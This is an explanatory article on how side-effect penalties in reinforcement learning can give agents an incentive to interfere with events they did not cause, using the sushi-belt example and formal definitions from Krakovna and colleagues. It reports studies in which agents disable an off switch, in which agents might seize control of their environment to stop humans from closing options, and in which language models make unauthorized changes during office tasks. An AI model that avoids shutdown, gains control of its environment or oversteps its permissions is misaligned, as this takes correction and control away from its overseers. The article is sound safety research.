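# Interference incentives: why penalties for side effects can make an agent stop events that would have happened anyway

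## Side-effect penalties and the states they compare

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. Researchers have tried to discourage side effects by subtracting an impact penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the actual state of the world and a reference state, called the baseline. Some versions of the penalty create an interference incentive, in which the agent also gains by stopping events it did not cause, such as by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. Whether this happens depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

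### The vase on the shortest path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water on the most direct route. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even if it is working as designed. The reward gives the vase no value, so even a tiny saving of time is enough reason to take the direct route.

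A designer who thinks of the vase can add a negative reward for breaking it, but can't do the same for side effects they haven't thought of. Amodei and colleagues mention short-circuited sockets and damaged walls, and doubt that anyone could identify and penalize every possible disruption. The usual remedy is to patch the reward after each mishap. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) object that this is tedious and does not prevent damage that nobody has yet seen or foreseen. They connect the difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI puzzle of how to specify everything an action does not change.

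Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A general penalty on change is a rough substitute for the environment part. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to hurt than to help. That is plausible for an office or a kitchen, but much less so for a place where things are already going badly.

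A general penalty would also carry over from one job to the next, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and the lead author of much of this work, told the podcast AXRP that a heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture than everything humans want. But Krakovna doubted that a useful measure could ignore human preferences. For example, nobody minds if a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, unless the water was special in some way.

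Real AI systems also have this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as an unauthorized change. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark measures whether the agent had permission to make a change, not whether the change did harm.

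Developers tend to use words to instruct agents to limit side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a rule to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and recommends, for example, archiving old promotional emails rather than deleting them. Such a rule relies on the model's judgment of what counts as a side effect, whereas an impact penalty requires a numerical measure.

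### Adding a penalty to the reward

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step the world is in some state s, which includes where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to its next state. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 three steps away is worth γ³ now.

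A no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Repeated no-ops usually serve as the baseline policy, the default course of action that represents what would happen without the agent's intervention. In a gridworld, a toy world laid out in squares, the no-op is one of the available moves. It is harder to define outside toy worlds. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

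With a penalty, the agent's total reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and d is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number. The factor β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. Lindner and colleagues show that most proposals in the literature fit this form, so that researchers can examine the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately.

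The value of β can determine whether the robot avoids the vase. Suppose that walking around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, and that breaking it produces a total deviation of 0.5. If β = 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 points, so the robot still breaks it. If β = 10, the penalty is 5 points, so the robot walks around it.

The robot might instead have the job of making an omelette, worth 50 points, which it can't do without breaking eggs. Breaking them also adds up to a deviation of 0.5. At β = 10 the penalty is 5 points, so the robot gets 45 points if it makes the omelette and none if it doesn't, and it breaks the eggs. At β = 200 the penalty would be 100 points, more than the omelette is worth, so the robot would leave the eggs unbroken.

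The vase and omelette examples come from *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which uses them to argue for a penalty rather than a hard constraint. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette at any reward, while a penalty permits it if the reward is large enough. The formula itself does not distinguish between breaking eggs, which the task requires, and breaking the vase, which is avoidable. The difference in behavior comes only from weighing the penalty against the task reward, so a robot would break the vase if the detour around it were long enough.

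A good deal therefore depends on β, the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) choose the highest value that still allows the agent to complete its task. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) similarly suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. They loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified.

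### Three baselines

Write s₀ for the state in which the agent began and sₜ for the state after t steps.

The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state of the world when the agent began. It stays fixed, so even after a thousand steps the penalty still compares the current state with s₀.

The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The designer finds this state by running the baseline policy from s₀ for t steps, usually in a simulator.

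The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The simulation starts from sₜ₋₁, the state one step ago, so the baseline includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

### Three deviation measures

Two of the three common measures rest on reachability, which expresses how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let n be the number of steps a policy takes to get from state x to state y. Then

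R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γⁿ that any policy can achieve

This equals 1 if the agent is already in y, shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach y grows, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. Without randomness, that probability is either 1 or 0.

Unreachability is the simplest measure:

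d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline. Once the agent has done one thing it cannot undo, the measure may already be at its maximum of 1, so further damage adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) observe that a reward for reversibility does not distinguish between breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability, which the 2018 paper introduced, looks at every state x that the world could be in:

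d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. The formula averages how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that nobody can repair. The world has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four when both vases are whole, but only two after it breaks the first vase. With γ = 1, the relative reachability deviation from the intact room is then 2/4, or 1/2. After the agent breaks the second vase as well, it can reach only one state, and the deviation rises to 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases. If the agent could glue a vase back together, the relative reachability deviation would still be above zero with γ below 1, because the repair takes time.

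Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies k auxiliary reward functions, each describing something the agent might have been asked to do instead. Let Vᵢ(s) be the discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued goal i as well as possible. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/k) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

The reasoning is that damage tends to affect many goals at once. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint with every goal that needs a clean floor, so the designer does not have to guess the right goals. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, and in their small gridworlds as few as five were enough to deter side effects. If each goal is to reach one particular state, Vᵢ becomes the reachability of that state, and relative reachability is a special case of this penalty except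 in how it treats gains.

Their original formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline. For each goal, it compares what the agent could attain after its chosen action with what it could attain after a no-op. It then divides the total by a scaling term so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. To cover delayed consequences, they add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from then on.

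### Counting losses or counting every difference

The formula for relative reachability truncates differences at zero with max(…, 0), and the one for attainable utility takes their absolute value, but designers can use either function with either measure. Truncation penalizes only losses, meaning states or goals that have become harder to achieve than they are from the baseline, while the absolute value penalizes gains as well.

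Suppose that only the second vase is broken in the baseline, and only the first is broken in the actual state. Compared with the baseline, the agent can no longer reach the state where only the second vase is broken, but it has gained access to the state where only the first is broken. The truncated deviation is 1/4 and the absolute deviation is 1/2.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable in order to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. In the baseline it is then off and can attain nothing, so hiding or disabling the switch only increases what it can attain relative to the baseline. A truncated penalty, which counts only decreases, ignores this gain, whereas an absolute penalty, which also counts increases, can penalize it heavily.

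Experiments partly support this argument. Using the initial inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled an off switch in a gridworld, while agents with absolute versions left it alone. This pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing every difference can discourage changes that people would welcome.

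### When only the agent causes change

In the room with the vase, nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so a no-op leaves any state unchanged. If the robot does nothing from s₀ onward, the world stays in s₀, so the initial inaction baseline is always s₀, the same as the starting-state baseline. Every deviation measure gives the same value for both, and the two can't be distinguished by experiment in such a world. Krakovna and colleagues note this about one of their own test worlds, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. When nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the stepwise inaction baseline is sₜ₋₁, so the penalty compares the states just before and just after the last action.

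Some recent theory assumes that the world doesn't change unless the agent acts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility as one of five ranked objectives for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. In the one-step version of that framework, the no-op by definition leaves the world unchanged, so the baseline is whatever the agent currently believes the state to be, which is easy to compute. This definition suits environments where only the agent causes change, but it fails in a room with a clock on the wall, an example Turner and colleagues use. After an hour of no-ops, the clock's hands have moved, so the state differs from s₀.

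## Why a penalty on change makes an agent stop events it did not cause

The usual example of a world that changes by itself is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a revision of the paper that introduced relative reachability, describes a belt carrying a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. A robot has an errand elsewhere in the restaurant. If the designers reward it only for the errand, it has no reason to touch the dish. But suppose they also penalize it for any difference between the restaurant's current state and its state when the robot started. The dish was uneaten then, and eating it can't be undone, so the robot now gains by taking the dish off the belt.

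On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave a simpler example involving a sandwich. Once somebody eats the sandwich, the agent can no longer do anything with it. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open therefore has a reason to take the sandwich away.

People sometimes do want a robot to take something off a conveyor belt. The first version of the 2018 paper has a second scenario in which the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. That reward is the only difference between the two scenarios. Designers who want a rescue can include a reward for it in the task. The sushi scenario has no such reward, and as a post from the Future of Life Institute points out, an agent with no side-effect penalty would behave correctly there, so the penalty itself creates the problem.

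The reasoning that leads from the penalty to the removal of the dish has five premises:

1. The penalty counts a change whatever its cause.
2. The world changes even if the agent does nothing.
3. The agent can prevent some of that change.
4. Preventing it lowers the deviation that the penalty measures.
5. The penalty saved is larger than the cost of prevention.

If all five conditions hold, the agent earns more by preventing the change than by letting it happen. This is true even if the task reward is correct and the agent learns successfully. An agent that is better at maximizing its reward will find the removal more reliably.

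### A plate with five states

The following small model illustrates the argument with numbers. A plate of sushi can be on cell 1, 2 or 3 of a belt, off the belt, or eaten. It starts on cell 1 and moves forward one cell per step, so if the agent does nothing, the diner eats it at step 3. Before then, the agent can take the plate off the belt, and it can put the plate back on any cell. There are 20 steps, the agent has no task, and for now, moving does not itself reduce its reward.

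The penalty is relative reachability with the starting-state baseline and γ = 1, so a state adds to the deviation only if the agent can no longer reach it. The agent can reach all five states from cell 1. It can still reach them all when the plate is off the belt, because it can put the plate back, so the deviation there is 0. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can reach only one of the five states, and the deviation is 4/5.

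If the agent leaves the plate alone, that 4/5 counts against it at each of the 18 steps from step 3 to step 20, so the total penalty is 18 × 4/5 × β = 14.4β. If it takes the plate off in time and leaves it off, it incurs no penalty.

The result also holds when γ is 0.9 instead of 1. A plate off the belt then counts as a small deviation, because putting it back takes a step. Removing the plate at once incurs a total penalty of 0.4β over the 20 steps, while leaving it alone incurs about 13.1β.

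### What happens when a premise fails

The formula d(sₜ; s₀) takes two states as inputs, and neither records who changed what. If the agent picked up the plate at step 3 and fed the sushi to the diner itself, the penalty would still be 14.4β. Krakovna told AXRP that the agent would receive the same penalty whether it destroyed the sushi or only watched someone eat it. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduces a larger simulated world for testing side effects, says that a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side effects".

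This also undermines the main reason for penalizing change, which is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Customers of a sushi restaurant want a belt that keeps moving and plates they can empty, and a snapshot of the restaurant at opening time doesn't capture either.

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent can no longer reduce its penalty by interfering. From step 3 onward the diner has eaten the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. Designers can't get the same result by dropping the baseline and rewarding the agent for what it is still able to do. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show that a plain reward for being able to complete future tasks gives the agent a reason to take food from a person. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) expect the same of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over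 its future states. An agent that maximized empowerment would probably avoid breaking vases, but it would also try to prevent irreversible events it did not cause.

If the world doesn't change by itself, as in the room with the vase, the agent has nothing to prevent. A designer who tests the penalty only in such a room will see no interference, even if the penalty would give the agent a strong incentive to interfere in a restaurant.

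If the agent can't prevent the change, for example because the belt runs behind glass, it receives the same penalty whatever it does, so the penalty can't affect its choices. The exception is an agent that controls when the episode ends, which could avoid most of the penalty by stopping before the diner eats. More capable agents can prevent more changes. A robot arm can lift a plate, while a robot that could also lock the restaurant's front door could save every plate on the belt. A penalty that looks harmless on a weak agent may therefore cause interference when designers reuse it on a stronger one.

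Preventing an event doesn't always lower the measured deviation. In the plate model, whether it does depends on what the agent can do with a plate it has removed. The table gives the total penalty over 20 steps with γ = 1. Where the agent removes the plate, the figure assumes it does so at the step that gives the lowest total.

| Where the agent can put the plate back | Relative reachability: leave it | Relative reachability: remove it | Unreachability: leave it | Unreachability: remove it |
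|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell | 14.4β | 0 | 18β | 0 |
| Cell 3 only | 15β | 7.8β | 20β | 20β |
| Nowhere | 15β | 15β | 20β | 20β |

If the agent can put the plate back only on cell 3, it can never restore the starting state, because the plate leaves cell 1 at the first step, either along the belt or in the robot's hand. Unreachability measures only whether the agent can return to the starting state, so it stays at its maximum of 1 from then on, and removing the plate doesn't reduce the penalty. Under relative reachability, removing the plate reduces the penalty by 7.2β, because three of the five states are still reachable when the plate is off the belt and only one is once the sushi is eaten. If the agent can't put the plate back at all, removing the sushi makes as many states unreachable as eating it does, so the agent has no reason to interfere even under relative reachability.

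The sushi gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues built resembles the middle row. Even if the agent pushes the dish off the belt, it can't return both itself and the dish to where they began. The unreachability penalty is therefore constant, and the agent leaves the sushi alone. A 2019 post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, notes that this amounts to penalizing every step, and that the penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". On AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artifact of the gridworld and said she would have expected a reversibility penalty to cause interference. The first row of the table is consistent with that expectation. An agent that can return to the starting state avoids 18β of penalty by removing the plate, which is even more than under relative reachability.

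The last premise, that the saving exceeds the cost, depends on β and on how much effort prevention takes. An appendix to the first version of the 2018 paper works this out for another small model. The agent can put the sushi away, at a movement cost of m, and then go to its goal, which is worth g. Or it can wait one step while the person eats, and then go to its goal. The calculation uses the starting-state baseline and adds up the losses over all states instead of averaging them. The agent's total reward is

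g − m − β(2 + 2γ) if it puts the sushi away

g − β(2 + 3γ + 2γ²) if it waits

Subtracting one from the other shows that putting the sushi away is better whenever

β(γ + 2γ²) > m

With γ = 1, the agent interferes if β is greater than m/3. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent will put the sushi away unless β is low.

Choosing a low β doesn't always prevent interference, because the penalty needs enough weight to deter damage. In the plate model, suppose the agent could save c points of effort by knocking the plate to the floor at step 3, and count a ruined plate as the same state as an eaten one. The penalty deters this if 14.4β is greater than c, but it also gives the agent a reason to take the plate away from the diner if 14.4β is greater than the effort of removing it. A weight can therefore stop the agent from ruining the sushi and still let the diner have it only if removing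 the plate takes more than c points of effort. In the sushi gridworld, removal takes no extra effort, because the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. Choosing the highest β at which the agent still completes its task, as Krakovna and colleagues do, makes interference more likely to be worth the effort.

The incentive to interfere also grows with the length of the episode. The agent is penalized once for removing the plate, but at every remaining step for an eaten plate. In the plate model, removing the plate lowers the total penalty by 2.4β in an episode of 5 steps, 14.4β in one of 20 and 798.4β in one of 1,000. Discounting later penalties would slow this growth, but an agent that stays in one place for a long time can still have reason to put a lot of effort into preventing a small permanent change.

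### The 2016 warning and the spinning fan

Amodei and colleagues described the problem in general terms in 2016, two years before the sushi example. They consider penalizing the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state and an initial state, and call this a "very naive approach". An agent penalized this way would resist every source of change, including the natural course of the environment and the actions of other agents. They then suggest comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, such as standing still, to factor out what would have happened anyway. This is the idea behind the inaction baselines. They tested neither version experimentally.

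They also warn that the result may depend heavily on how the designer describes the state and measures distance. For example, a spinning fan could count as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one. If the description includes the angle of the blades, the state differs from the starting state at almost every moment, and a penalty on that difference gives the agent a reason to stop the fan, ideally with its blades back at their original angle. If the description includes only whether the fan is running, the turning blades don't count as a change, and switching the fan off incurs a penalty. Whether the world counts as changing by itself therefore depends partly on which variables the designer includes.

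Reachability measures handle the fan better than a simple distance does. The blades return to every angle on each turn, so with γ = 1 a running fan makes no state unreachable, however finely the designer records the angle. These measures do worse with a clock that also shows the date, if the agent can stop and restart it but can't set it back. Each passing minute makes one more reading unreachable, while stopping the clock keeps all the later readings reachable. Relative reachability from the starting state would therefore give the agent a reason to stop the clock.

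Lindner and colleagues discuss a coarser description of the world as one possible way to keep an agent from reacting to irrelevant detail. A system that forecasts demand for an online shop, for example, doesn't need to model each customer separately. They see two limits to this. A coarse description still includes some changes that nobody minds, such as changes in the weather. And an advanced system might better predict the consequences of its actions if it could revise its own description of the world, but then the designers would no longer control how detailed that description was.

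Another possibility is to average over time. Wainwright and Eckersley needed to score side effects in a grid world full of patterns that grow, die and oscillate by themselves. They record how often each square holds each type of object over a run of 1,000 states, instead of comparing single states. A pattern that flips back and forth has nearly the same averages whenever the run begins, as would a fan. This works for change that repeats, but a plate of sushi doesn't come back once somebody has eaten it, so comparing averages with those from the starting state would still show a difference.

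### Clinginess

In 2018 Turner found the same problem with a different kind of penalty, called whitelisting, and named it clinginess. A clingy agent prevents other people from having the effects that it avoids itself. With whitelisting, the designer lists the acceptable kinds of change and penalizes the agent for every other kind. If "vase becomes broken vase" is missing from the list, the agent has a reason not to break vases and also to stop anyone else from breaking them.

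One commenter on *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner's post about whitelisting, considered clinginess the most damning of the method's known flaws. The commenter's standard was that adding a safeguard to an aligned AI should not misalign it. Whitelisting fails this standard because the AI would try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe, not only its own impact. The penalty with a starting-state baseline also fails it in the sushi restaurant, where the robot would have left the dish alone without the penalty.

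A whitelist penalty depends on the kind of change and doesn't need a snapshot of the starting state, yet it leads to the same behavior. Both penalties apply to a change whether or not the agent caused it. Replacing the snapshot is therefore not enough, because the penalty must also exclude changes the agent didn't cause.

### Leaving a condition alone and keeping it true

Computer scientists had drawn part of this distinction long before anyone proposed impact penalties for reinforcement learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wrote about software agents that plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

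They propose two kinds of instruction to prevent this. dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make condition C false, even if it then can't carry out the user's order. The weaker restore(C) lets the agent make C false while it works, as when it decompresses a file to search it, but requires it to make C true again by the end unless that conflicts with the user's goal.

Weld and Etzioni distinguish instructions not to disturb a condition from instructions to make it true. Suppose the condition C is that all of Gore's files are read-protected. An agent told not to disturb C must not make any protected file readable, but if Gore's .plan file was readable to begin with, the agent doesn't have to protect it. One advantage is that instructions not to disturb conditions are always consistent with each other, whereas instructions to make conditions true can contradict each other.

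The sushi raises a different question, because the condition holds at the start and someone else is about to end it. Informally, Weld and Etzioni ask only that the agent create no new violations, which would allow it to stand by while Gore makes a file readable. Their formal definition is stricter. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, at every step j and for every instance of C (each of Gore's files, for example),

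if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

Weld and Etzioni's definition compares each later state with the starting state and, like the starting-state penalty, does not account for who made the change. It matches the informal rule only because they assume that the agent alone causes change. Without that assumption, an agent would violate the definition by letting Gore unprotect a file, and "do not disturb" would become "keep true". They list this assumption of a static world among the most important to weaken in later work.

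Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics" treats a duty to stop other people as a separate matter, called vigilance. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Vigilance is an attempt to cover the part about inaction. A prompt that asks whether you really want to delete all your files is a primitive form of it. For the general case, the paper suggests adding a term to each instruction that specifies whose actions it covers. With "self", the agent answers only for its own actions. With "Sam", it also tries to prevent violations by Sam, and with "everyone", by anybody. A penalty on distance from the starting state has the same effect as "everyone", although its designer never made that choice.

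Weld and Etzioni expected vigilance to cause problems. Because the agent doesn't know what other users are trying to achieve, it might tidy up in ways that conflict with their goals, or start while they are still working. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. They suspected users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

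## The formal definition of an interference incentive

For some time, Krakovna could explain interference only by using the sushi restaurant example. She told AXRP that the idea was hard to describe exactly, and that other researchers who used the sushi gridworld had not always interpreted it as she intended. In 2020, she and her colleagues published a definition that applies to any reward a designer adds to discourage side effects, whether or not the reward compares the world with an earlier state.

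### Removing the task reward

The definition assumes that an agent should depart from the baseline policy only to complete its current task. Interference is a departure for some other purpose. Watching the agent doesn't settle what its purpose is, because a robot with an errand has to move anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore take the errand away and check whether the agent still has a reason to act:

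1. Choose a baseline policy π′, such as repeated no-ops.
2. Set the task reward to zero in every state. The agent then receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux, the part that the designer added to discourage side effects. For an impact penalty, r_aux = −β · d.
3. For each policy π, work out the discounted auxiliary reward it can expect from the initial state s₀:

   W(π) = expected value of r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + …

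4. Compare the results. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int has W(π_int) > W(π′).

As Krakovna put it on AXRP, if nobody rewards the agent for a task, it should do nothing, "as opposed to going around taking sushi away from humans".

In the plate model, with the starting-state baseline and no discounting of later penalties, leaving the plate alone has a value of −14.4β and removing it has a value of 0, so there is an interference incentive. With the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty and no policy can do better, so there is no interference incentive.

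The test gives the same result for any positive β, because β multiplies the value of every policy equally. If the designer counts the effort of lifting the plate as part of the task reward, that effort doesn't affect the result either. The difference W(π_int) − W(π′) is the size of the incentive, which the designer can compare with the effort.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues used the definition to examine a reward of their own. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks in the same place later. If the robot breaks the vase while crossing the room, it can't put flowers in it later. Krakovna told AXRP that breaking the vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment with no later tasks.

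They model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task, which begins in whatever state the current task left behind. Each possible future task i consists of reaching one goal state and is worth 1. The agent receives

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the future task will be task i. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of goal i from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, because they treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step and 1 − γ as the probability that the future task begins.

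If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula rewards reversibility. With many possible tasks, it rewards the agent for keeping its options open. The formula contains only the current state s, with no baseline.

### A world with two states

To show that this reward causes interference, Krakovna and colleagues use a world with two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it to x₁, from which it can never return, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always chooses a. For example, x₀ could be a full plate and x₁ an empty one, where a lets the diner eat and b prevents it.

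There are two possible future tasks, reaching x₀ and reaching x₁. Their values are:

| Current state | Value of the task "reach x₀" | Value of the task "reach x₁" |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | γ |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |

From x₀ the agent can do either task, although reaching x₁ takes one step. From x₁ it can do only one of them. The reward per step is therefore (1 − γ)β(F(0) + γF(1)) in x₀ and (1 − γ)βF(1) in x₁. Adding up all the steps gives

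W(always a) = r_aux(x₀) + γβF(1)

W(always b) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ(F(0) + γF(1))

The gain from staying put is the difference between the two:

γβ(F(0) − (1 − γ)F(1))

This is positive, and the agent has an interference incentive, whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1).

With γ = 0.9 and both tasks equally likely, the baseline policy is worth 0.545β and staying put is worth 0.95β, a gain of 0.405β. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to make the task of reaching x₁ at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching x₀. As γ approaches 1, even a tiny chance of the x₀ task is enough to make the agent stay. A designer could choose probabilities that favor the states the world is about to enter, but that would require knowing in advance which events to allow, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

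Although x₀ is the starting state in this example, the reward isn't defined in terms of the starting state. The agent stays in x₀ because it can still reach x₁ from there, but couldn't return from x₁. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent can prevent an event that would close off more options than it opens up. Krakovna added in a note to AXRP that such an agent might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and to prevent humans from eliminating options. To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding each future task only to the extent that an agent that had followed the baseline policy could also complete it. They prove that this is enough in worlds without randomness.

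### Empowerment

Empowerment leads to the same problem. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later senses, or how much the choice of actions could reveal about the outcome. In a world without randomness that the agent can fully observe, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent could bring about in a given number of steps. In the plate model, an agent that can put the plate back anywhere can bring about all five states, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. After the diner has eaten, only one state is possible and empowerment is 0, so an agent that maximizes empowerment will take the plate.

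Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave simulated agents only one aim, to maximize their empowerment. In one experiment, lava that would kill the agent on contact spread across a small world made of blocks. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island to stand on, others dug tunnels, and some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

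By building the dam, the agent clearly stops a process it did not start. If the baseline policy is to stand still, the island and the tunnels also count as interference, although neither stops the lava. Few people would object to these actions, since the agent is only saving itself. But the formal test treats stopping lava and taking somebody's lunch alike, because in both cases a policy other than the baseline earns more of the auxiliary reward.

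Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing only a loss of empowerment relative to the baseline state, but this would miss some side effects. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, the vase would break and the sushi would survive. The agent might have as many options as before, so its empowerment could stay the same and it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase. Relative reachability avoids this because it measures the reachability of each state separately instead of counting reachable states.

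Other researchers have built assistants that maximize the empowerment of the person they help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how such assistants affect a bystander, using 400 generated gridworlds in which a user and a bystander walk to goals among movable boxes. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. The assistant's task was to help the user, so the bystander's loss is a side effect of that task, not interference in the formal sense.

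### Interference, side effects and offsetting

The same movement of a robot arm can count as interference in one restaurant and as the task in another. What matters is where the agent's gain comes from:

| What the agent does | Why it gains | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase on the shortest path | It finishes its errand sooner | Side effect |
| Takes sushi off the belt during an unrelated errand | It avoids a penalty for an event it did not cause | Interference, and also a side effect |
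| Takes a vase off the belt when rewarded for doing so | It earns the task reward | The task itself |
| Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | It avoids a penalty for its own earlier action | Offsetting |

The third row is a hard case for the definition because a starting-state penalty has an interference incentive there, even though taking the vase is not interference. Taking the vase serves the task, but the test removes the reward for the rescue. The incentive does no harm here because the penalty and the task favor the same action. The test therefore shows what an auxiliary reward encourages, but the designer still has to decide whether that is unwelcome.

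The formal test does not detect offsetting. Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase has fallen and broken. Without a task reward, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty, so there is no interference incentive. With the task reward restored, however, the agent may take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back, because a saved vase counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues found this behavior in 2018. It is interference in the informal sense, since the agent departs from the baseline policy for a purpose other than the task. The formal test misses it because an agent that starts from s₀ without a task reward has no reason to save the vase, and so never has anything to undo.

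The test also ignores interference that comes from the task reward itself. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants, without an auxiliary reward, to infer the user's goal and help with it, and gave them the power to freeze the bystander for three time steps. These assistants reduced the bystander's control in 96% of layouts. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the bystander's movements were noise that made it harder to serve the user's goal.

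Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that the definition was a candidate and "not quite right". It gives wrong results in some random environments. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that it also concerns only the best policy. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 0 for doing nothing, −1 for running the errand and leaving the sushi alone, and −0.5 for running the errand and taking the sushi. Doing nothing is best, so this reward creates no interference incentive under the definition. But if the errand is then worth 10 points, the agent gets 9.5 points for taking the sushi and only 9 for leaving it. Krakovna agreed that the ranking of the other policies matters once there is a task, and said she had not got very far in defining what that ranking should be.

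### What happens by default and what should happen

The baseline policy can have terrible results. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) described an agent driving a car toward a red light while a pedestrian crosses the road. If the agent now does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian. In the comments, Adam Shimi suggested that an impact measure should also judge whether the baseline is good, so that the agent is penalized for changing a good baseline but still acts differently when the baseline is bad.

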